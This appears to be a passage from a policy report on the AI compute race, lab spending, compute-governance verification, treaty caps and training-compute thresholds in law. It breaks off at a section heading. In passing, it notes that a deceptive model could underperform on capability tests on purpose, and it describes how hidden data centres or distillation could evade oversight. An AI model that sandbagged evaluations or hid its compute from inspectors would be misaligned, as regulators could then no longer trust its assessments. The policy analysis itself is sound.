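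A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that capability decides most races, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

If two teams have full enmity (e = 1), µ = 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, even its own, both stay at complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 from that point raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, or half a percentage point. Winning is worth 1 more than losing, so this adds 0.005 to its expected utility. But the team would win half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected utility by 0.005. The two effects cancel, so the team gains nothing by cutting corners.

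Now suppose each team knows both capabilities, 1.5 for the leader and 1.2 for its rival. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, its score would be 0.7, and the rival could overtake it by dropping to 0.49. The rival would then have a 49% chance of success, whereas losing would give it nothing. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead, so that the rival could win only by abandoning safety altogether. This creates a 70% chance of disaster. Leads vary from race to race, and the average risk is 42%.

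If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker it is, the more corners it cuts, and the average risk is 33%. The formulas give these results for other cases, all with µ = 2:

| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information is dangerous in this model because teams can learn that a race is close, which is when they gain from cutting corners. Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, but if teams know only their own capability and µ is high, extra teams make it less likely that a weak and reckless one will win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more firms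 shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite about information. In their model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The two results differ mainly because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can answer a rival that speeds up. Laboratories release AI models every few months and watch each other closely, so their situation is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. Armstrong's would fit a final sprint better, though the race may have no finish line.

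*Racing to the Precipice* also treats capability as a matter of luck, whereas laboratories try to buy it. The model can explain why close rivals would skimp on safety testing, but it does not by itself explain why they buy chips.

### What the laboratories say they want compute for

Anthropic has given the most detailed reasons, because it had to publish a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The evidence therefore relies heavily on one company's prospectus, which had to warn investors about the risks to the business.

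The most obvious reason is demand from paying customers, since every answer a model gives uses chips. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, more than on anything else, and took in $11.6 billion in revenue (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that too little capacity could send customers to competitors and too much could leave the company without enough revenue to pay for it. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites these remarks and reports that Anthropic plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of expected growth.

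Amodei said that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring. Chips and power are scarce, and the companies that rent them out have their own uses for them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic has begun leasing data centres of its own, and *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) quotes its plans for dedicated power generation. Even if nobody believed in AGI, firms would still race for capacity, because each firm that signs long contracts for fear of being shut out leaves less for its rivals and gives them the same fear.

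Laboratories also want compute because AI has begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to delegating hours of work to agents. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was speeding up the research. At a possible later stage, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", agents would build and train new models themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that closing the loop is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If better AI produces the next improvement sooner, a small lead can grow by itself. Laboratories therefore have a strong reason to be slightly ahead now, and they also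 need chips to run the agents that do the research.

If such a lead grew large enough, it might become decisive, meaning that nobody could catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes something like this about the first powerful AI, but the laboratories' public statements support that idea only loosely. According to Quartz, Amodei wrote in an earlier essay of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and the strategic problem it would create. In September he added that not building AI may place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Both passages are about who holds power in the world, and the second is more about states than companies. A company that hoped for a decisive lead over its competitors would have good reasons not to say so in a prospectus.

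Fear of less careful rivals is easier to document. Amodei writes that Anthropic has looked for a "middle way" between leaving the technology to others and building it recklessly. It wants to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, and so start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. To set this example, Anthropic has to stay at the frontier, which requires chips. The weakness of this argument is that every laboratory can use it about the others. If each considers itself the most responsible, each has a reason to speed up. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic and then quit the industry, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel.

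Karpf explains the race more simply, as a few lightly regulated companies competing for market share and investors' money. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time and, by Karpf's account, boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Quartz reports that Amodei himself called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". Investors reward growth, and AI companies need compute to grow, but the cost can also alarm investors, as it did in the autumn of 2026.

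### The spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects their figures, along with the guidance they gave investors for the full year:

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
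| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | roughly $45 billion (the remainder) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

In January the four had expected to spend about $640 billion. The total has fallen slightly since July because Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion, but Microsoft attributed the cut to late deliveries by other companies. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the year's total at nearly three times that of two years earlier.

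Anthropic rents most of its compute, so its spending appears mainly as commitments to future payments. Its amended prospectus disclosed $895.4 billion of these commitments, and a further amendment on 10 November raised the figure to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. At that rate, a year's revenue would be about $67 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due, though revenue had grown by 45% in a single quarter. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that these bills are fixed while customers can leave at any time.

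Forlini gives a different total for Anthropic of $542–567 billion, made up of $417 billion for deals that start in 2026 and 2027 and $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. The same article separately lists deals worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX and $125.2 billion in rent for Anthropic's own data centres. If those do not overlap with the rest, the sum is $788–813 billion, close to the "roughly $800b" in Mowshowitz's account. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on conditions or comes with a right to cancel, which leaves about $682 billion in firm commitments.

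Industry totals vary for similar reasons. Klein reports that investment is running at $1 trillion a year, but he adds Oracle and SpaceX to the four companies in the table and multiplies one quarter's spending by four. The same multiplication would put the four companies alone at $840 billion, well above their guidance, because they spent less earlier in the year. Some totals include leased equipment, while others count only cash purchases. Adding Anthropic's commitments to Google's and Amazon's investment would count some hardware twice, because Anthropic's rent helps pay for chips that Google and Amazon buy.

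The companies are now drawing the money from their reserves or borrowing it. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion. Google's was negative in the third quarter. According to *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026), shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell by as much as 13% when it reported this on 28 October, wiping out $500 billion of market value, although revenue had grown by 25%. The fall then spread to other technology shares. The Next Web reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. Chip makers in the PHLX index lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

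If companies were building mainly to please shareholders, the fall in share prices should have slowed the building. At the end of October, Amazon and Google still told investors to expect considerably more spending in 2027. But most of the fall came later, so the companies' next round of guidance will be a better test.

### Whether demand explains the spending

Many people in the industry would say that companies are buying chips because they lack the capacity to meet customer demand for AI, and that AGI isn't needed to explain the spending. Fitzgerald, who counts how often executives mention superintelligence when presenting their results, found no mentions at Amazon or Google, whose executives talked about demand instead. Amazon, which spends the most, focuses on renting its computing capacity to others.

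The market for rented chips supports them. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, is "largely sold out through 2027". Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use and renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher. These renewal prices are more reliable evidence than statements from executives who sell capacity, since those executives have an interest in exaggerating a shortage. The best evidence is that prices for CoreWeave's older Ampere and Hopper chips rose by 30% to 50% in one quarter. A laboratory that only wanted to train the most advanced model would prefer the newest chips, so rising prices for old ones suggest that many people simply have work to run.

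Belief in much more capable AI may still matter, because some of the customers are AI laboratories. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and its bill for the next twelve months equals about a tenth of what the four companies in the table will invest this year. To Google, that is ordinary customer demand, but Anthropic told investors that it needs "enormous and increasing quantities" of compute to develop and train frontier models as well as to run them. The silence about superintelligence on earnings calls is also weak evidence that this belief is unimportant, since the calls are for shareholders who want to hear about revenue, and researchers at Google DeepMind have published safety plans for AGI.

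The length of the contracts is harder to explain by present demand. No customer has promised to use Claude in 2045, and some of Anthropic's agreements require it to pay even for capacity it leaves idle. A company signs such contracts only if it expects far more demand than it has now, and it would hardly expect that unless it also expected far more capable models. The two explanations are therefore largely the same for the laboratories. Demand probably accounts for most of what the cloud companies are building this year, so their situation looks more like joint growth than the laboratories' does.

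A glut of chips would help distinguish between the explanations. If chip rents fell sharply and the laboratories kept signing new contracts at the same rate, demand from current customers could no longer explain those contracts.

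## Why computing power can be governed

Laboratories that agree to slow down, or governments that order them to, need a way to check that everyone complies. Sastry and colleagues argued in February 2024 that computing power provides one, because frontier models need a great deal of it and because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable and has a concentrated supply chain. The industry has changed so much since then that each of these five premises needs testing again.

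### The five premises

Part of the evidence that compute matters is how much developers have spent on it. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. The operations a chip could perform per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so developers must have bought far more chips. But the premise that compute matters applies to general-purpose models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. The growth of inference does not undermine this premise, since inference needs chips too, but it weakens rules that count only training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that such rules are still useful as a first screen but are not sufficient on their own.

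Compute is detectable because large clusters need large buildings and a lot of power and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can be before outsiders can no longer detect it. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. In one study, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew only 3.2 megawatts, so the study did not test sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Frontier training runs draw well over 10 megawatts, but many smaller runs do not.

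Compute is excludable because a chip can do only so much work at once, and its holder can deny other people access. The US government had no such control over the RSA encryption algorithm, which it tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. But the excludability of chips does not extend to the models trained on them. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, and, as with Beam, a finished model needs only a few chips to run. This is why Sastry and colleagues want to regulate development as well as use.

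Compute is easier to quantify than talent, which is usually measured crudely, for example by citation counts. Chips can be counted, at least in principle. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only 15% to particular sites, though it looked only for large ones. It is even harder to find out what the chips have been used for. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

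The premise that has held up best is that the supply chain is concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan still makes almost all the most advanced chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and three firms make the high-speed memory. By comparison, each good covered by nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Restrictions on chip exports give China a reason to build a separate supply chain, but Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

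### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for these properties, although they disagree among themselves about which policies would be desirable.

Visibility means knowing who is building powerful AI. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to notify the US government before a frontier training run and to report large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order still showed that such reporting is administratively workable, though nobody found out how honestly a company with something to hide would report. Visibility might also calm a race between countries. During the Cold War, American overestimates of Soviet missile strength created pressure to build more missiles, and governments could make the same mistake about each other's data centres.

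Allocation means steering compute towards particular people or projects. The National AI Research Resource, a US programme, does this by giving researchers access to computers they could not otherwise afford. Governments could also favour defensive projects, such as tools for finding software flaws, so that defences exist before dangerous capabilities become cheap. Much more drastically, governments could create a compute reserve, buying most of the newest chips and releasing them at a chosen pace, much as a central bank manages the money supply. The reserve would be expensive, its chips would lose value in storage, and its managers would have enormous power over a whole industry.

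Enforcement means using access to compute to make people follow rules. A cloud provider could refuse a very large job until the developer produced the results of a safety audit, and could cut the developer off for breaking the terms. Sastry and colleagues also describe, as an idea to investigate, chips that would start a risky run only after several parties had approved it, modelled on the locks that stop any one person from using a nuclear weapon alone.

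### What inspectors could establish

Countries that distrust each other would want better evidence than a company's own report. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into monitoring chips at declared sites, tracking new chips from the factory to a declared site, and finding undeclared sites.

The technology seems good enough to monitor declared sites. Inspectors and cameras could watch the machines, instruments could measure power and network traffic, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. If doubts remained, the owner could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This would be convincing, but the owner would lose all the income from the chips. Tracking new chips also looks feasible while so few factories make them.

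Undeclared sites are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state tried to conceal a site, nobody could rule out one with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. They estimate that about a million chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of records, so the largest hidden cluster could have roughly a million chips at most. That limit is still worryingly high, because a million H100s running at 30% of their peak speed could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about six weeks, although it is very unlikely that anyone has them all in one place.

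Ansari rates 20 hardware-based methods by how close they are to use. Five of them concern monitoring:

| Method | What it could establish | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Usable now |
| Classifying workloads | Whether a job is AI training | Usable now if the cloud provider cooperates |
| Identity checks | Who is renting the chips | Near-term |
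| Power monitoring | Whether a large cluster is running | Usable now for rough detection |
| Meters on chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research and development |

Programs that classify workloads have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested them against customers who try to mislead the programs. Meters on chips would give much stronger evidence. One design would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the meters and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use, or about five and a half to eight years in all.

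Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. This is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's optimism about declared sites, because their fallback is a person who can enter the building and turn off the power. A treaty signed in the next few years would therefore depend heavily on inspectors, whom governments may find harder to accept than a meter. Ansari also argues that chip monitoring could realistically aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than require hardware that nobody can break into.

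### Where to set an international cap

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which limit training compute. One is a treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Another, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), proposes a "Compute Pause Button". The other two are *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre.

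The costs below are for renting enough chips to reach the limit. They use Sastry and colleagues' 2023 assumptions that an H100 rents for $5.60 an hour and runs at 30% of its peak speed. Newer chips would lower these costs.

| Proposal | Banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Cost of a run at the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | $5 million |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | $50 million |
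| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | $5 billion |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | $5 billion |

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped Beam and Apertus, the open models from Reflection and the Swiss supercomputing centre, but allowed Llama-3 8B. Under the version Barnett describes, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one of even moderate size. A cap of 10²⁵ would have allowed Apertus and stopped GPT-4, which took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. Beam's pretraining was well under that cap, but it was perhaps a third of the model's total compute, so Beam could have reached the limit if the cap also counted reinforcement learning.

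A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training compute would have allowed even Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶. If the compute used in the largest training runs has kept doubling every six months since Grok 4's release in July 2025, it passed 10²⁷ early in 2026, and the cap would now stop those runs.

Miotti and Aguirre would also limit processing speed, to 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s respectively. At full speed, a cluster at Miotti's limit would need just over three years to perform 10²⁷ operations, and one at Aguirre's would need about four months. Nuclear inspectors use a similar measure called "breakout time", the time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Speed limits can affect developers who are far below the limit on total compute. Reflection's pretraining cluster had a peak speed of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, above Miotti's limit, although the run used a three-hundredth of the total compute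 he would allow.

A lower cap leaves a wider margin of safety but is harder to enforce. At 30% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days, and a site that size is too small for satellites to find reliably. Scher's treaty therefore sets its monitoring level at 16 H100s. A cap of 10²⁷ would be much easier to check, but it would suffice only if nothing trained with less compute is dangerous enough to ban.

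### A ban based on what AI can do

An American bill from September 2026 would ban AI systems based on their abilities. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a permanent ban on AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because matching people is enough, the ban would cover much of what laboratories call AGI as well as superintelligence. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

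The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of them: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is serious because a program that bluffs at poker deceives humans, and a court would need to know how much deception triggers the ban.

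Unlike a compute cap, a ban based on traits would cover a dangerous model that took little compute to train, and better algorithms would not make the ban obsolete. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, other countries may never be able to confirm that its owner has deleted every copy. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. The bill would require developers to submit plans before they start, and officials would need some early sign of how capable a planned model might be. The amount of compute is an obvious one, so a ban on traits may need a compute threshold to work.

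The bill would also commit the United States to seeking an international ban. Roll Call reports that in the same week, President Trump told the United Nations he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

### Surveillance, small users and power

Computers hold records of nearly everything people do, so any scheme to monitor computing could become a scheme to monitor people. Sastry and colleagues reply that the rules should cover only the chips in large AI data centres. In 2022, those chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A cloud provider can also count the hours a customer rents without looking at the customer's data.

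They give a similar reply about the burden on small users. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which the 2023 executive order applied, would have cost at least $100 million by their account and over $500 million on the assumptions behind the table of caps. No university laboratory spends that much on a training run. But this reply holds only for high thresholds. On the same assumptions, a run at Scher's monitoring level of 10²² FLOP would cost about $50,000, and 16 H100s fit in two standard servers, so a treaty that strict would cover many university departments.

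The objection that compute governance concentrates power is harder to answer. Whoever can veto a training run can also favour friends or punish critics, and large companies may try to turn the rules against smaller rivals. Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving advance controls for risks too large to compensate for afterwards, with court review, public reports and revision of the limits at least once a year. These safeguards are sensible in a country with independent courts, but they would do less to restrain an authoritarian government or an international body that no court could overrule. Leaving compute unregulated would not remove the problem either, since a few companies already control most of the largest clusters.

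### Erosion as algorithms improve

Genewein and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of three each year. This is at the low end of the estimates that Barnett cites, which run up to sixtyfold. At the threefold rate, something that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. At the sixtyfold rate, the same reduction would take about 20 months. Meters on chips might take five and a half to eight years to come into wide use, and by then dangerous training runs could be small enough to fit in unmonitored sites.

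Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the cap whenever a model matched an earlier one's test results with less compute. That keeps the rule up to date, but it also brings more users, including smaller ones, under it. Sastry and colleagues reply that the developers with the most compute should still build the most capable models, since better methods help them too. On their view, compute governance mostly gains time, which society should use to build defences. This answer is stronger when the danger comes from having better AI than everyone else than when a model could help someone design a pathogen. Such a model stays dangerous after better ones appear, unless the defences are ready.

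Barnett would go further and restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more efficient. One way to enforce this would be to track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Sastry and colleagues preferred to govern chips partly because civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can control people. If a cap can last only with controls on research, it loses much of that advantage.

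## Training-compute thresholds as a proxy for risk

The treaty proposals would forbid training runs above a certain size. The compute thresholds that governments have adopted only impose duties, mostly to test, report and publish, on developers whose training runs exceed a given number of operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) compares these thresholds with the rule that the Federal Reserve gives extra scrutiny to American banks with at least $250 billion in assets. A bank with $251 billion isn't necessarily riskier than one with $249 billion, but supervisors have to draw the line somewhere.

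A compute threshold determines who has duties, but does not itself measure danger. More compute tends to lower a model's error, lower error tends to bring more capabilities, and more capable models tend to be riskier. None of these links is exact. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the use of compute but calls it a "very crude proxy for risk".

### The laws and their numbers

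The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. As Heim and Koessler explain, the developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its number of business users.

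President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order is no longer in force, but three states have adopted the 10²⁶ threshold.

California's SB 53 came first. The law, archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines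 this as the risk that a model contributes, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage.

The New York State Senate's amended text of the RAISE Act uses the same definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 also requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies as its main difference from the New York and California laws. The dates for the states come from Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

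| Law | Compute line | Revenue test for heavier duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Duties on general-purpose models in effect since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
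| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, many duties in 2028 |

### Counting one run

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives rough figures for a model of GPT-4's class: a trillion parameters and ten trillion training tokens. If the model uses every parameter on every token, pretraining takes

6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is six times the European threshold but 60% of the American one. The developer would have to notify the Commission, but the three state laws would not apply to the developer, even if it had billions in revenue.

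Now suppose the developer adds reinforcement learning that takes another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York count this compute too, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the company becomes a frontier developer in California immediately and in New York from January. For the same model, it needs a full safety framework if its revenue last year was $600 million, but has only the lighter duties if its revenue was $100 million.

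Beam is harder to classify because its pretraining used only a third of the European compute threshold, but reinforcement learning would bring the total to about 10²⁵ if the chips ran at the same efficiency in both stages. Whether European law presumes that Beam poses systemic risk could therefore depend on how Reflection calculates that total.

### What goes into the total

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pretraining and that recounting after every adjustment to a model would be a burden. They added that the omission would be small, because later training usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. This advice was reasonable in 2024, but it would now miss most of the compute for a model like Beam, so the lawmakers who decided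 to count later training made the better choice.

The laws are less clear about the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is data produced by other models or simulations. Recital 111 of the EU Act, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the law, includes this compute. The definitions in the California and New York laws don't mention it. Suppose a laboratory spends 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP having an old model write training text, then 6 × 10²⁵ training a new model on that text. The total under the EU Act is 1.1 × 10²⁶, but under the state laws it is probably only 6 × 10²⁵, which would leave the new model outside them.

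Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, creates a similar gap. A small model can gain much of a large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra, but the amended definition has no such clause.

The laws also have to deal with people who adapt somebody else's model. If a small company downloads an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of its own, California's definition of a frontier model seems to include both amounts, which would put the adapted model over the threshold. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", and the small company used only a fifth of the threshold. The most likely reading is that nobody has duties for the adapted model. California's earlier bill, SB 1047,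 which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the California State Assembly analysis. New York's law clearly doesn't cover companies that only use other people's models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

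Inference after release doesn't count towards any of these totals.

### The case for a cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler prefer compute to other measures largely because it is available early. A developer has to estimate its compute before training to budget for it, so the developer and the regulator can know in advance whether the rules will apply. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the training data or the model's design. Compute also tracks spending, so a threshold exempts most small firms. By their estimate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $7 million and one of 10²⁶ costs $70 million. These figures are about a seventh of those in the table of treaty caps, partly because Heim and Koessler assume that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, while the table assumes $5.60.

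Tests of what a model can do are closer to what regulators care about, but like the proposed ban on dangerous traits, they can't be applied until the model exists. A developer could also choose tests that make its model look good, and a deceptive model could underperform on purpose. A compute threshold is harder to game, because a developer who simply trains with less compute usually gets a weaker model.

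The argument depends on keeping the first set of duties light. If crossing the threshold only requires a company to notify someone and run some tests, including a harmless model by mistake puts little burden on the company. The test results can then determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler would generally not use compute to choose those safeguards, and would let a developer drop precautions that turned out to be unnecessary.

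This defence works better for models that the filter catches by mistake than for dangerous ones that it misses. In Europe, the Commission can still designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a scientific panel can alert it to one. California has no equivalent. SB 53 doesn't cover a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever it can do. It also excludes specialised biological models of any size, because it covers only models designed for general use. The revoked federal order did have a separate threshold for biological models. Heim and Koessler were unsure that such a threshold made sense, since biological tools take so little compute and depend more on the quality of their data. But the gap is real, and California's legislature acknowledged part of it in SB 53's findings, which state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risk in future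 and may need further legislation.

### Hooker's attack on fixed numbers

Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One complaint was that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private information, but these harms also appear in models far below either threshold, so they can't explain why the thresholds were set where they were. The thresholds make sense only as a guess about future dangers, and Hooker doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

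Better algorithms make any fixed compute threshold harder to defend. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, performance that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, when Biden signed the order, would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ by October 2026. That is about the size of Beam's pretraining run and well below even the European threshold. Anyone who thought in 2023 that such performance deserved oversight has reason to worry that a much smaller run can now achieve it outside the rules.

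Heim and Koessler partly answer this by arguing that a given level of capability need not stay equally dangerous. If defenders gain more from AI than attackers, or society learns to cope, the threshold can fall more slowly than algorithms improve, or even rise. They also object that Hooker misdescribes what existing laws use thresholds for. This objection is fair but limited. A filter can be useful without being accurate, but one that never changes will gradually sort models by something other than what its designers intended.

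Hooker observed that no deployed model met the American threshold, but Grok 4, released a year later, used about five times that amount of compute. In Heim and Koessler's terms, the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was meant to cover models above the existing frontier, whose abilities nobody had seen. Three states have written that number into law since the frontier passed it. The threshold still covers the most advanced models, but it no longer gives regulators the early warning it was meant to provide.

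Hooker also warned that vague counting rules would invite manipulation, because a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. California's instruction to include reinforcement learning closes one loophole, but companies can still use synthetic data and distillation to stay under the threshold, and those close to it have an obvious reason to do so.

### When the gains come from inference

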